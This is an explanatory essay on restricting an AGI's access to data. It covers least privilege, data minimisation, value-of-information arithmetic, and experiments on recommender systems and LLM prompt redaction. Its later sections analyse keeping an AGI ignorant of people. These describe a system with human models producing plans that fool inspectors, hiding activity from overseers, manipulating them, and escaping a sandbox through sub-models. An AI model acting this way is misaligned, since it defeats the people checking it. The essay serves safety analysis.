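# Giving an AGI only the data access it needs, and keeping it out of private life

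## The proposal and the ideas behind it

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. One proposal in AI safety would give an AGI only the access rights that its decisions require and keep it out of people's private lives. An access right is permission to read, change or use a given piece of data or a given tool, such as permission to open a hospital's patient files or to send e-mail from somebody's account.

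Engineers have applied similar limits to ordinary software since the 1970s and are now trying to apply them to AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a browser, files or e-mail to pursue a task over many steps. Nobody has yet run a system that everyone accepts as an AGI under limits of this kind.

In his undated essay *Data Access*, Daniel Holmberg briefly proposes that developers build an AGI with "only the absolute necessary access rights" for making decisions and advancing human knowledge, and that they keep it from interfering with private life. He argues from plausibility and reports no experiments.

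### Holmberg's argument

Holmberg starts with how much data an AGI would need. Current systems train on Big Data, which ideally has volume, variety, velocity (frequent updates) and veracity (accuracy). He suggests that a more human-like system might make good decisions with far less. He gives the example of language, which today's systems learn from large amounts of written text. An intermediate system could apply what it had learned from one language to the next, and a full AGI might pick up a new language from a very small sample of its syntax. Holmberg thinks the same could be true of every kind of learning.

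The example supports less than he concludes from it, because it concerns the data a system needs to learn a skill, while the proposal concerns the data a system needs to make a decision. A doctor who had learned medicine from only three textbooks would still have to see a patient's blood test before choosing a dose. Similarly, a system that can learn from very little data may still need private facts about the person it is dealing with.

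Holmberg thinks an AGI that held our personal information could breach every level of digital society. His concern covers both a system with "wrongful intentions" and one that merely acts in ways nobody intended. It does not depend on the system being conscious, although he uses "AGI", "strong AI" and "conscious AI" interchangeably and defines none of them.

He grants that an AGI with wide access could also do immense good, but he still rejects giving it that access because "we can't really risk to take that bet". He sees "better safe than sorry" as the core of AI safety engineering. He doesn't estimate the probability or size of either the harm or the benefit. Refusing wide access makes sense if the possible harm is much worse than the lost benefit, or if it is irreversible. But withholding data can hurt people too. For example, a hospital that keeps its records from a good diagnostic system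 will miss some illnesses that the system would have caught.

Holmberg's conclusion, that an AGI should get only the data access it absolutely needs, is much easier to accept if the opening claim is right and an AGI can decide well on little data. Withholding the rest would then do almost no harm to its decisions. If the claim is wrong, every restriction makes its decisions worse, and somebody has to weigh that harm case by case.

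He also narrows the proposal by conceding that access to personal data is unavoidable if an AGI is to be heavily involved in people's lives. He argues that people should not want that involvement, and he takes existing legal restrictions on weaker AI as a sign that they don't. The inference is loose, because voters may well want a law that stops a machine from rejecting job applicants on its own and still be glad to let one sort their mail.

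To put the proposal into practice, Holmberg relies on the GDPR, the European Union's existing data protection law, which he expects to cover AGI without blocking its development. He also relies on federated learning, an existing method that trains a model on users' own devices instead of on data gathered in one data centre.

### Privacy and the limiting of harm

Holmberg wants both to protect people from intrusion and to limit the harm that a misaligned system (one whose goals differ from what people intended) could do, but he does not distinguish between these aims. If an AGI ran a city's power grid, barring it from all personal data would protect residents' privacy, but the system could still black out the city. If the operators instead let it read every household's consumption but gave it no control over the switches, they would limit the harm and sacrifice privacy.

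Writers on one of these aims have often set the other aside, sometimes openly. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a report on computer records about people. The committee observed in a footnote that computers which control power systems or traffic do not typically need identifiable information about anyone, so it left their social risks outside the report's scope. That was reasonable for a committee on personal records, but the power system is the main case for somebody worried about a misaligned AGI.

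By contrast, Tao (2025), in *The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely*, lists limits on an AI's access to resources among the mechanisms that society should set up, with the stated purpose of reinforcing the controls inside the AI. These limits are a second line of defence against harm, and they would make sense even if the resources had nothing to do with any person.

The two aims overlap because keeping personal data from a misaligned system also stops it from using that data to impersonate, blackmail or persuade people. Each measure still needs to be checked against each aim separately.

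### Least privilege

The security half of the proposal is the principle of least privilege, which holds that a program should get only the access rights its task requires. Its standard source is Saltzer and Schroeder (1975). *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* states that every program and every user should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The idea came out of practical work on Multics, an early computer system that many people used at once. Saltzer described the system's security in a 1974 article, which, according to *Security Design Principles* (2012), listed five design principles from his experience there. The 1975 paper extended the list to eight.

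Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate controlled access with an airline, whose employees have different rights over the same data because they do different jobs. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent can also print the full passenger list, but only for flights he or she handles. The airline may want to deny the reservation agent that list, so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management.

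The main reason for the rule is that a program with few privileges can do little damage if it goes wrong. The rule also reduces the number of ways in which privileged programs can interact, and after a misuse, investigators have fewer programs to check. The military's "need-to-know" rule applies the same principle. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight principles because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. That remains the best argument for applying least privilege to an AGI, since developers can limit what the system can access without first establishing that it is well behaved.

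Another principle on their list, fail-safe defaults, is just as close to Holmberg's thinking. A system should start with no access, and designers should have to justify granting a permission, not withholding it. Mistakes then tend to be noticed, because a program that lacks a permission it needs stops working and someone complains. A permission granted by mistake can go unnoticed for years.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about security, which they explicitly distinguished from privacy. They defined privacy as the ability of a person or organisation to determine whether, when and to whom information about them is released, and security as the techniques that control who may use or modify a computer and its contents. Security can help protect privacy, but an airline could follow least privilege perfectly, letting each clerk see only the screens their job requires, and still hold far more information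 about its passengers than it should.

### Data minimisation

The law deals with that surplus through data minimisation, the principle that personal data must be limited to what is necessary for a stated purpose. Personal data are information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The principle grew out of the fair information principles of the 1970s, but more slowly than summaries usually suggest.

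The HEW committee of 1973 proposed five basic principles, which included openness about the existence of record systems and a person's right to correct a record. Another is an early form of purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. Under this principle, people must be able to prevent such reuse if they have not consented to it. None of the five requires an organisation to collect less data. The committee raised that issue in a separate list of questions for anyone planning a new system, which asked whether the same purposes could be achieved without the data and whether the data items were "limited to those necessary for making required administrative decisions" about individuals. The second question is very close to Holmberg's formula, though it was written about half a century before there were AI agents to apply it to. The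 committee left it as advice and doubted that anyone could write workable criteria for when a personal data system should exist.

A firmer version soon followed in the United States. *Senate Report No. 93-1183*, on the 1974 privacy bill, describes a requirement that federal agencies collect and keep only personal information that is "relevant and necessary" for a purpose set by statute.

The international version was even less strict. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose members include many of the world's major economies, issued its *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* in 1980. The guidelines state that the collection of personal data should be limited and that data should be relevant to their purpose, but they do not specify the limits. The explanatory memorandum mentions the "minimum necessary" only as one possible limit among several, and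 records that some of the experts who drafted the text doubted whether relevance belonged in privacy protection. When the OECD (2013) revised the guidelines, it kept the sentence on collection limits word for word. *Data Protection Principles for the 21st Century* (2022) recounts how the guidelines nevertheless became the foundation of most national data protection laws. Later laws were stricter. The GDPR, for example, requires that personal data be limited to what is necessary for the purposes of the processing.

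Data minimisation and least privilege sound alike but apply to different parties. Least privilege applies to a program and covers any right it might hold, including the right to open a valve. Data minimisation applies to the organisation that collects or holds the data, and covers only personal data, even when no program is accessing it. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015) states that organisations must therefore erase or effectively anonymise personal data as soon as the purpose no longer requires it. An archive of personal data that nobody can open may satisfy least privilege but still breaks data minimisation if nobody needs it.

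The ideas behind the proposal depend on someone first defining the job. The six data protection regulations discussed in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (2024) all require a collector to define a specific purpose in advance and then keep to data relevant to it. Holmberg's purpose for an AGI is to make decisions, advance knowledge and do "other great things", and nearly any fact about anyone could be relevant to that. With a purpose this broad, "necessary" would exclude almost nothing, which is the weakest point in his wording. The proposal restricts little until people divide an AGI's work into tasks narrow enough for somebody to say what data each one needs.

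### How an AI comes to hold private facts

Defining the task well does not settle where to place the limit, because an AI can acquire a private fact in four ways, and an access rule that blocks one may not affect the others.

A model can retain a fact from its training data and repeat it long after training has ended. Access rights at run time (when the trained system is in use) don't prevent this, because the system doesn't need to open a file to repeat the fact.

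People also give a system information while using it, for instance by pasting a doctor's letter into a chatbot and asking what it means. The user decides what the system sees, and may well include more than the question requires. *Rescriber* (2024), a study of data minimisation for chatbots, argues that software designers cannot minimise data alone and that users need to take part.

An AI agent can fetch data itself. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent e-mails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The agent searches the mailbox and chooses which messages to read, and many of them will come from people who never agreed to let an agent read them. Least privilege fits this way of getting data best, because each search or retrieval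 is a separate request that a permission system can allow or refuse.

The last route is inference, which here means working out a fact that a person never disclosed from data that somebody did disclose. The idea is old. HEW's committee counted as personal data anything that gives a clear basis for inferring a person's characteristics or actions, such as the mere record of presence in a place or attendance at a meeting. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that somebody might discern information through statistical tests without direct access to it, but left the problem out of their tutorial. Inference is hard for any access rule to prevent, because the system requests only data it is allowed to have. This is a particular problem for Holmberg, who hopes for an AGI that learns a great deal from very little data, since such an AGI would presumably also be good at working out secrets from very little.

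### Why AI agents are the nearest test

AI agents are the closest available thing to the system Holmberg had in mind. They take open-ended instructions in ordinary language, have access rights to real people's data, and decide which tools to use and when.

Deciding what access is necessary is harder for an agent than for an Android app. An app usually does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and an analyst can check the list against the code. An agent's needs depend on the user's request, which can change, so, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, there is no developer to list them and no fixed code to check. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to post a comment saying the job is done on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, but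 have no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. Nobody could have listed those permissions before the user made the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions, and someone or something has to work them out again. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the choice each time as a trade-off between more access for better performance and less access for safety, which is Holmberg's bet applied to a single task.

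If an agent of 2025 or 2026 gets around a limit, there is little reason to expect the same limit to work on a more capable system. If the agent fails to get around it, that is weaker evidence that the limit would work on an AGI, which might find a way that the agent missed. This evidence is strongest when the limit does not depend on what the system knows or wants. For example, a system cannot read a file that nobody has connected to it, though it may still be able to guess what the file contains.

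## How much data a decision needs: the theory and the experiments

Even when a system has one narrow task, somebody has to work out which data the task needs. Decision theory has a measure for this called the value of information, which is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by learning a fact before choosing.

### A lender's decision

Suppose an AI system decides whether to approve loans. The lender gains 10 when a borrower repays and loses 50 when one defaults. Nine in ten applicants repay. If the system knows nothing else about them, it should lend to everyone, because a loan is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average and a refusal is worth 0.

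Now the system can see each applicant's income. The 80% of applicants with higher incomes repay 95% of the time, and the 20% with lower incomes repay 70% of the time. A loan to a higher-income applicant earns 7 on average, and a loan to a lower-income applicant loses 8. The system should therefore refuse everyone with a lower income, which raises average earnings per applicant to 0.8 × 7 = 5.6.

Health records split the higher-income applicants into 5% who repay at a rate of only 76% and 95% who repay at 96%. Lending to the first group loses 4.4 on average, so the system should refuse them too. If the records change nothing among lower-income applicants, whom the system refuses anyway, the average rises to 0.8 × 0.95 × 7.6, or about 5.78.

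| What the system sees | Whom it lends to | Average gain per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the individual | Everyone | 4 |
| Income | Higher-income applicants | 5.6 |
| Income and health record | Higher-income applicants without a worrying record | about 5.78 |

Income is worth 1.6 per applicant to this lender, and the health record adds about 0.18. The general formula is

VOI = Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ EU(a | e) − maxₐ EU(a)

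Here *e* is a possible result of looking (such as "higher income"), P(*e*) is its probability, *a* is an action, and EU is expected utility, the average payoff weighted by probability. The sum is the lender's expected payoff if it looks and then takes the best action for each result. The formula subtracts the best expected payoff without looking. For income, that gives 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 0 − 4 = 1.6.

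A fact has value in this sense only if it could change the choice. The lender breaks even at a repayment rate of about 83%. If the health records had instead split the higher-income applicants into groups that repay at 85% and 96%, the system would still lend to all of them. The records would then have no value for the decision, even though they would help predict who repays.

### Why free information never hurts an ideal decision-maker

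The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that the value of free information cannot be negative for an ideal decision-maker. He was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A gambler could estimate a horse's chances from the fact that a champion jockey is riding it, or from that fact and many others. Ayer asked why the gambler should prefer the estimate based on more evidence if both are correct for the evidence behind them. Good answered that acting on more evidence has at least as high an expected payoff. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out Good's proof and its history.

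The proof is that a decision-maker who looks first can choose a different action for each possible result, but can also take the single action they would have chosen without looking. Looking therefore cannot lower the expected payoff, and raises it unless one action is best whatever the result.

*Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) includes a version for decisions made over many steps, which is closer to an AI agent's situation. If a decision-maker acts optimally, giving it more observations never lowers its expected value.

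Good's result assumes that looking takes no money, time or effort, and that the decision-maker updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and then chooses the action with the highest expected utility. It also assumes that looking leaves the options themselves unchanged. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who would spoil the novel by first finding out who the villain is. Similarly, if people learned that lenders read health records, some might stop going to the doctor. Pettigrew (2024) notes in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* that the result can also change under other theories of rational choice, including one that gives special weight to risk.

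The theorem holds whatever the decision-maker wants. A system that meant to defraud the applicants could also expect to do at least as well with their health records as without them. A misaligned system might have a real use for data that its operators never wanted it to have, so its own estimate of what it needs is a poor guide to what it should be allowed to access. People would have to calculate the value of the data using their own goals for the task.

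### Why "necessary" needs a tolerance

The health record is necessary if "necessary" means that the lender would do worse without it, but so is every other free fact with some chance of improving a decision. The theory rules out facts that could never change the choice. The value of the remaining facts can be arbitrarily small, and there is no natural point at which data stop being necessary.

Somebody therefore has to set a tolerance, meaning how much worse the decisions may get in exchange for using less data. Without the health records, the lender still earns 97% of what it would earn with them, so it needs the records if the tolerance is 2% but not if it is 5%. The lender's figures give no reason to prefer either tolerance.

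The formula also leaves out harm to the people whose records the system reads. With 1,000 applicants, the system would read the health records of the 800 with higher incomes to refuse 40 of them, about 30 of whom would have repaid. The lender gains 176, or 0.22 per record. If losing privacy harms each person by more than the equivalent of 0.22, reading the records does more harm than good, even before counting what those 30 people lose by not getting a loan. The lender's accounts don't include either harm, so someone else has to supply the figures. European data protection law has its own test of necessity, which a later section covers.

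A tolerance applied to each fact separately can also fail when there are many facts. If the lender may ignore anything worth less than 0.2, it could ignore ten facts worth 0.18 each and lose up to 1.8 if their values add up. The value of one fact can also depend on another. A bank balance from January or June alone may reveal little about whether someone is saving, but the two together could show it.

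How much data a decision needs also depends on the available actions. Suppose a guarantor offered the lender a sure payoff of 7 for each applicant. If the lender knew only applicants' incomes, it could do no better than take the offer every time, so knowing incomes would be worth nothing. An organisation can sometimes reduce the data it needs by changing the terms of the decision, for instance by asking for a deposit.

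### Looking first, and having no fixed task

The value of information is an average, calculated before anyone looks at the data. For 760 of the 800 higher-income applicants, the health record does not change the decision, but the lender can find out which 760 only by reading all 800 records. An applicant with an unremarkable record could fairly complain that the system read it for nothing, though the lender could also fairly reply that it had no way of knowing beforehand. One response, discussed in a later section, is to have a separate filter read the data and pass on only what matters. Someone must also have compared earlier borrowers' health records with their repayments to learn that the risky group repays at 76%.

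All of this assumes one known decision, which a general-purpose system doesn't have. De Lara (2026) proves in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* that every possible piece of information is at least as valuable for one decision problem as for another exactly when the first problem is equivalent to the second plus an independent one, with the payoffs added together. The values of information then add up as well. If the lender's system also sets prices for health insurance, the records are worth 0.18 for the loans plus whatever they are worth for the insurance.

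Each independent task can thus add to a fact's value but never reduce it. With enough tasks, even a fact useless for lending is likely to help with at least one of them. This is a mathematical form of the earlier objection that Holmberg's purpose for an AGI is too broad.

### Film ratings and the people behind the average

The same problem arises in recommender systems, which use a person's past choices to suggest films, songs or products. Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, asked how much of a person's history these systems need. They defined the minimum as the smallest number of ratings per person that keeps the loss of recommendation quality within a threshold, λ. They considered applying λ to the average loss across all users and to each user's loss separately, but did not propose a value for it.

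In their main experiment, Biega and colleagues used data from about 2,500 people who had each rated at least 45 films on the recommendation site MovieLens. They gave the recommender every rating from 70% of these people, but at most 1, 3, 7, 15 or 100 ratings from each of the others. The recommender then predicted ratings that the researchers had held back, on a scale from 0.5 to 5 stars. They tried two kinds of algorithm. A nearest-neighbour algorithm finds the 30 people whose ratings are most similar, while matrix factorisation describes each person and each film by 30 numbers that it learns from the ratings. They also compared several ways of choosing which ratings to give the recommender.

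Matrix factorisation needed surprisingly little data. With only seven randomly chosen ratings from each person, an average of 90% of the data was withheld, yet its error rose only from 0.818 to 0.843 stars (measured as root mean square error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily). With a single rating, it rose to 0.876. The nearest-neighbour algorithm was more sensitive to missing data. Its error rose from 0.915 to 1.013 with seven random ratings, but only to 0.966 when the seven were for the most frequently rated films.

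This success is partly due to how easy the ratings were to guess. Biega and colleagues note that 61% of them were 3, 3.5 or 4 stars, so a program can get fairly close without knowing much about anyone. Personal data didn't improve the predictions very much, which is partly why so little was needed.

In one case in the experiment, more data also made the predictions worse. When matrix factorisation saw only a person's favourite films, its error rose from 0.886 with one film to 0.999 with fifteen. Biega and colleagues suspect that the extra favourites gave the algorithm an increasingly skewed picture of the person's taste. An ideal decision-maker would have allowed for seeing only favourites, but real systems often don't meet Good's assumptions, so less data can be better for them.

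The average loss was small, but some people's losses were large. A system that has to keep every user's loss within the threshold can therefore withhold less data than one that only has to keep the average loss within it. Biega and colleagues tried to use six characteristics, including how many films a person had rated and how varied their genres were, to explain who lost most. These explained at most about 10% of the variation for the nearest-neighbour algorithm and about 40% for matrix factorisation. Losses varied more among people with few ratings.

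Biega and colleagues report that users whom the system served better on full data, with lower errors, tended to lose more when it used less data. This is evidence against their suggestion that the people already served badly would suffer most. They also warn that marginalised groups may have to hand over more data than others to get equally good service, because a system has seen fewer people like them. That is plausible, but they did not test it. If it is true, much of the harm from setting a single tolerance for the whole population would fall on people who are unlike the majority.

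In *What Data is Really Necessary?*, Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025) looked separately for the smallest part of each user's viewing or listening history that kept a chosen share of the quality obtained from the full history. On Netflix data, an algorithm called EASE needed 49% of the histories to keep 98% of the quality, and 98.5% to keep all of it. On MovieLens data, a simpler algorithm needed as little as 15.5% of the histories to keep 98% of the quality, and almost all of them to keep all of it.

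The jump is partly due to how Leysen and colleagues measured quality. They treated the recommendations from the full history as the standard, so at 100% even a small change near the top of the list counts as a loss. Even so, changing the tolerance by two percentage points doubled the amount of data that was "necessary" for EASE on Netflix. People with histories of similar length also differed widely in how much they could leave out, so no single amount suited everyone.

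### How much can a chatbot do without?

In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) tested how much personal data nine language models need. They used 315 real messages from people to chatbots and 218 multiple-choice questions on medicine and law, all containing personal details. Another model, GPT-4o, marked details such as names, places and occupations. The researchers could then keep each detail, make it vaguer ("a city in the U.S." for "New York") or redact it by replacing it with a label such as "[GEOLOCATION]".

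For each message, a search program started with the most heavily redacted version that seemed feasible and restored details step by step until a version produced an acceptable answer. For the chatbot messages, the program put the original details back into the answer, and GPT-4o judged whether the result was as good as the answer to the full message. For the multiple-choice questions, the model had to answer correctly, and where the test repeated a question, it had to do so all five times.

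The table gives the shares of details that each model could do without, or had to see unchanged, according to Zhou and colleagues.

| Model | Redacted in chatbot messages | Kept unchanged in chatbot messages | Redacted in exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 5.7% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 7.6% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 79.6% | 10.5% | 91.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.5% | 11.9% | 79.5% |
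| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 75.3% | 12.2% | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 14.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 18.1% | 91.7% |
| Exaone Deep 32B | 60.4% | 22.2% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 69.7% | 32.1% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that more capable models tolerate more redaction. GPT-5 tolerated far more than the smallest Qwen model, but the trend among the other models is less consistent. Exaone, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), tolerated less redaction than a Qwen model with 7 billion. Without the smallest model, the range of tolerated redaction for chatbot messages narrows to 60–86%.

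It is also unclear how well the experiment measures need. A very small model might fail on a redacted message because the bracketed labels confuse it, rather than because it needs the name or the place. Zhou and colleagues leave the cause of the differences open. The program also puts the details back afterwards, so a model can write a good letter without seeing whom it is for. That is useful for privacy, but it wouldn't help the lender, whose decision depends on the detail itself.

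The redaction hid most of what it was meant to hide. Two other models tried to recover the missing details from the remaining text. They got 3% to 8% of the redacted details right, depending on the dataset, and 6% to 15% of those that the researchers had only made vaguer.

The models were poor at predicting how much data they needed. When Zhou and colleagues asked them to decide directly what to redact, the models usually revealed more than the minimum that the search had found for GPT-5. They often made a detail vaguer when they could have removed it. This suggests that an AI agent requesting its own access rights might ask for too much by mistake.

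The search is not a practical way to protect a chatbot message from the model's provider. To find the minimum, the program must compare against the model's answer to the full message, and by then the provider already has the data. Biega and colleagues had earlier faced the same problem with film ratings, since nobody could measure the loss from withholding a person's ratings without access to them. Zhou and colleagues suggest training small models that would predict the minimum on the user's own device.

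### Does a more capable AI need less data?

In *Data Access*, Holmberg assumes that a more human-like AI could make good decisions with far less data. The redaction experiment is some evidence for this at run time, since the strongest models needed very few of the personal details people had typed in. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the same holds for training; they used finished models and did not vary the training data. A strong model may need few of these details because it has already learned so much about the world.

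The recommender experiments point to such a trade. Biega's matrix factorisation could work with seven ratings from a new person because it had learned about the films from many other people's full ratings. Leysen and colleagues also shortened people's histories only after training their models, which for MovieLens used data from more than 100,000 other users. They regard reducing training data as a separate problem that will probably need different methods. In both experiments, the person using the system could reveal less because other people had already revealed a lot, so neither shows that a more capable system needs less data overall.

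Another problem with Holmberg's assumption is that information can be worth more to a more capable system, which can find new uses for it. A crude lending system that cannot find the pattern in the health records gains nothing from them, while a more capable one gains 0.18 per applicant. The redaction experiment could not show this effect, because it passed a redacted message as soon as the same model answered it about as well as the full message.

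Greater capability can therefore either reduce or increase the amount of personal data an AGI uses. It might well need less than today's systems to reach a fixed standard, such as planning a decent trip, but it could find a use for almost anything if it had to get the best possible result. Holmberg's assumption is most believable where people have decided in advance what counts as good enough.

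## An AGI that is never taught about people

Holmberg would let an AGI see personal data when a decision requires it. A stricter version of his proposal would keep the system ignorant of people altogether, starting with its training. The researchers who have argued for this mainly wanted to limit the harm a misaligned system could do. They worried that an AGI that understands how people think could be dangerous even if it held no private facts about anyone.

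### What could go wrong in a system that models people

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made the case in a 2019 essay, *Thoughts on Human Models*. Kumar worked at the AI company DeepMind, and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. A human model is any part of an AI system that represents how people think, what they want and how they behave. Much safety research relies on such models, because human values are hard to write down and it seems easier to have a system learn them from what people say, do and approve of.

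Their main worry is that a system with a good model of people will be harder to check. They imagine an AGI that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Engineers first run it on invented city data, and it produces sensible-looking plans with supporting arguments and figures. A plan that looks good probably is good if the system knows about transit and nothing about people. But if the system has also learned what people approve of, the plan may look good only because the system designed it to win the engineers' approval.

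To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of a system's plans are good, and inspectors pass 90% of the good plans and 20% of the bad ones. The probability that a passing plan is good is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. Now suppose the system gets no better at transit but learns what inspectors like, so they pass 80% of its bad plans. That probability falls to about 53%. The inspectors would also pass 85% of all its plans instead of 55%, so they might well think it had improved.

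Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student studying past tests instead of the material, which makes the test score a less reliable measure of what the student knows. They grant that leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem entirely. Engineers who keep rejecting and debugging a system until they like its plans also select, more weakly, for plans that fool them.

Ordinary programming mistakes are another reason for caution. The essay's toy example is an objective with the wrong sign, so that the system minimises what it should maximise. This mistake would make a puzzle-solver bad at puzzles, but it would make a system with a model of human preferences pursue what people most want to avoid. A faulty system that understood people could also work out which mistakes its overseers tend to make, hide its activity from them or manipulate them. In the essay's words, "Human modelling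 is very close to human manipulation in design space." Even if a system correctly cared about human values, outsiders could try to influence it by threatening what it cared about.

The remaining reasons are more speculative. A detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer, so a system could mistreat the people it simulates. And because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them well may come to contain a part that pursues its own goals, although Kumar and Garrabrant think this adds only a little risk.

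None of these dangers depends on private facts. A system could mislead its overseers by exploiting the general knowledge that people trust confident answers and skim long reports. Keeping it away from the overseers' medical records would do little to prevent this.

Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more practical work on systems without human models, because almost every proposal concrete enough to try relied on modelling people, and work that avoided this was mostly theoretical. They did not ask researchers to give up human models, and they conceded that avoiding them is difficult.

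It is unclear how people would put an AGI that was never taught about people to good use. Even if it could prove any theorem, somebody would still have to turn a vague human aim into a precise task that makes no reference to people. Precise specifications tend to leave out things that people care about, which is one reason researchers wanted systems to learn about people. Modelling people may also be the best way to perform well at many tasks. A task that looks independent of people can still involve information about them. The designer of a transit network needs to know something about the people who will use it, and even an abstract puzzle contains information about whoever set it.

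They conclude that designers should model people very well or not at all, and should choose early. Ignorance of people is therefore quite unlike an access right, which an administrator can grant for one task and withdraw afterwards.

### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes STEM AI, a design for an AI that does not model people. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which show what a model is computing internally, to make sure that none of this computation is about anything outside its sandbox (the closed set of problems it is supposed to work on).

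Hubinger assesses whether people would like a system that pursued its training objective (outer alignment) and whether training would produce such a system (inner alignment). He also asks whether developers could afford to train it and whether it would do what people want from an AGI.

He thinks STEM AI probably fails on outer alignment. The best possible solver of scientific problems would probably have goals that put it at odds with people, since resources and freedom from interference help with almost any problem. Developers might still prevent such goals from arising in practice, and he expects that to be easier if the system has no models of humans.

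Keeping the model's thoughts inside the sandbox would not be enough, because a model that thinks only about permitted problems could still build another model that thinks about everything else. Hubinger thinks developers could deal with this either by stopping the model from searching internally for ways to achieve a goal, or by making any such search "myopic", meaning that it aims at a fixed standard for the current answer and ignores wider consequences. He leaves it unclear which approach is right.

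The cost of training a STEM AI would depend on how hard science is for machine learning compared with language. Hubinger cited progress in theorem proving and protein folding but did not know how far it would go. Limited usefulness is a bigger obstacle. A STEM AI could not teach or negotiate, so it would hardly count as an AGI, although the new medicines and materials it produced might be worth more than all the work it couldn't do.

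Such an AGI also could not help align later AI systems, because that would require thinking about what people want. Hubinger worries that it might speed up technology enough to make dangerous AI easier to build, without making that AI any safer.

A STEM AI would be close to ideal for privacy. It would not need anyone's e-mail, so its operators would have no reason to connect it to a mailbox.

### Whether human oversight teaches a system about people

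In 2021 Garrabrant discussed the idea with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Shah started from the view that a system's task largely determines how much it learns about people. A physics system would learn little about people even if they helped to train it, because physics has little to do with them. A system that sells products has to understand people, however its developers train it.

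Garrabrant objected that human oversight would itself give the system information about people. Shah agreed that it could, depending on what people judge. If they judge only a system's results, such as whether its prediction matches a measurement, their feedback need not reveal much about them. But many safety methods also have people judge how the system reached its results. Nobody knows how to define good reasoning without drawing on human judgement, so this feedback would contain a great deal of information about the people who gave it. Shah guessed, with a number he admitted making up, that supervising the reasoning might multiply the information about people in a physics system's training by ten. For a marketing system it might add 1%.

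Shah replied that going without this supervision looked worse. A system rewarded only for its results has to find its own way of reasoning, which people might neither understand nor want. He expected oversight to work well enough to stop a system from manipulating people, even if it had learned something about them.

Garrabrant was much less hopeful about oversight. He thought researchers might learn, with perhaps twenty years of effort, to tell whether a model is thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a model is thinking about people to help them or to manipulate them. If all thinking about people were banned, inspectors might at least be able to check whether a model obeyed. He agreed that a system that discovers its own way of reasoning carries a different risk, but he did not claim to know which risk was greater and wanted researchers to study both.

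The disagreement depends largely on how well people can read a model's internal workings. If they can reliably detect manipulation, there is much less reason to keep a system ignorant of people. Ignorance is more useful if they can detect only what subject a model is thinking about, though it still requires transparency tools that can do that.

An AGI may also not stay ignorant of people. Shah thought that a STEM system somewhat smarter than people would be fairly safe, because it could hardly plan to deceive people without understanding them. But a vastly more capable one might study the outside world to get resources, and learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant also did not want anyone to rely on the approach for ever. The fast-learning AGI that Holmberg hopes for might need only a small sample of human behaviour to understand people.

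Shah became slightly more interested in systems without human models but still would not have put resources into them. He did favour steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, a shift that doesn't require solving any of these technical problems.

### The case for teaching a system what people want

The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues have developed almost the opposite design, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a machine both aim to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them, so the machine has to infer them from what the person does. Because it remains unsure, it has a reason to ask before acting and to accept correction. If the person reaches for the off switch, for instance, that is evidence that the machine has misjudged what they want.

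Suppose somebody asks an AGI to clear out a dead relative's house as cheaply as possible. An AGI that knew nothing about people might throw away the family photographs with the old newspapers because nobody had told it not to, while one that had learned what people value would set the photographs aside, or at least ask.

Respecting privacy also takes some understanding of people. A patient usually expects a doctor to discuss a diagnosis with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. A system that didn't understand why could follow written rules, but would have no basis for deciding cases the rules didn't cover.

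The argument is strong for a system that acts on people's behalf, and Kumar and Garrabrant concede much of it in their list of difficulties. The argument is weaker for a system that predicts protein shapes, because people can state that goal precisely and test the answer.

Learning preferences also reduces privacy, because a machine that learns from what people do has to observe them. It could learn from published books that people generally treasure family photographs, but it might have to read a particular person's letters to learn what that person would want to keep. Russell's approach therefore gives up some protection from intrusion to try to limit harm, and it would need limits on whom the machine observes and for how long.

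### Filtering a subject out of the training data

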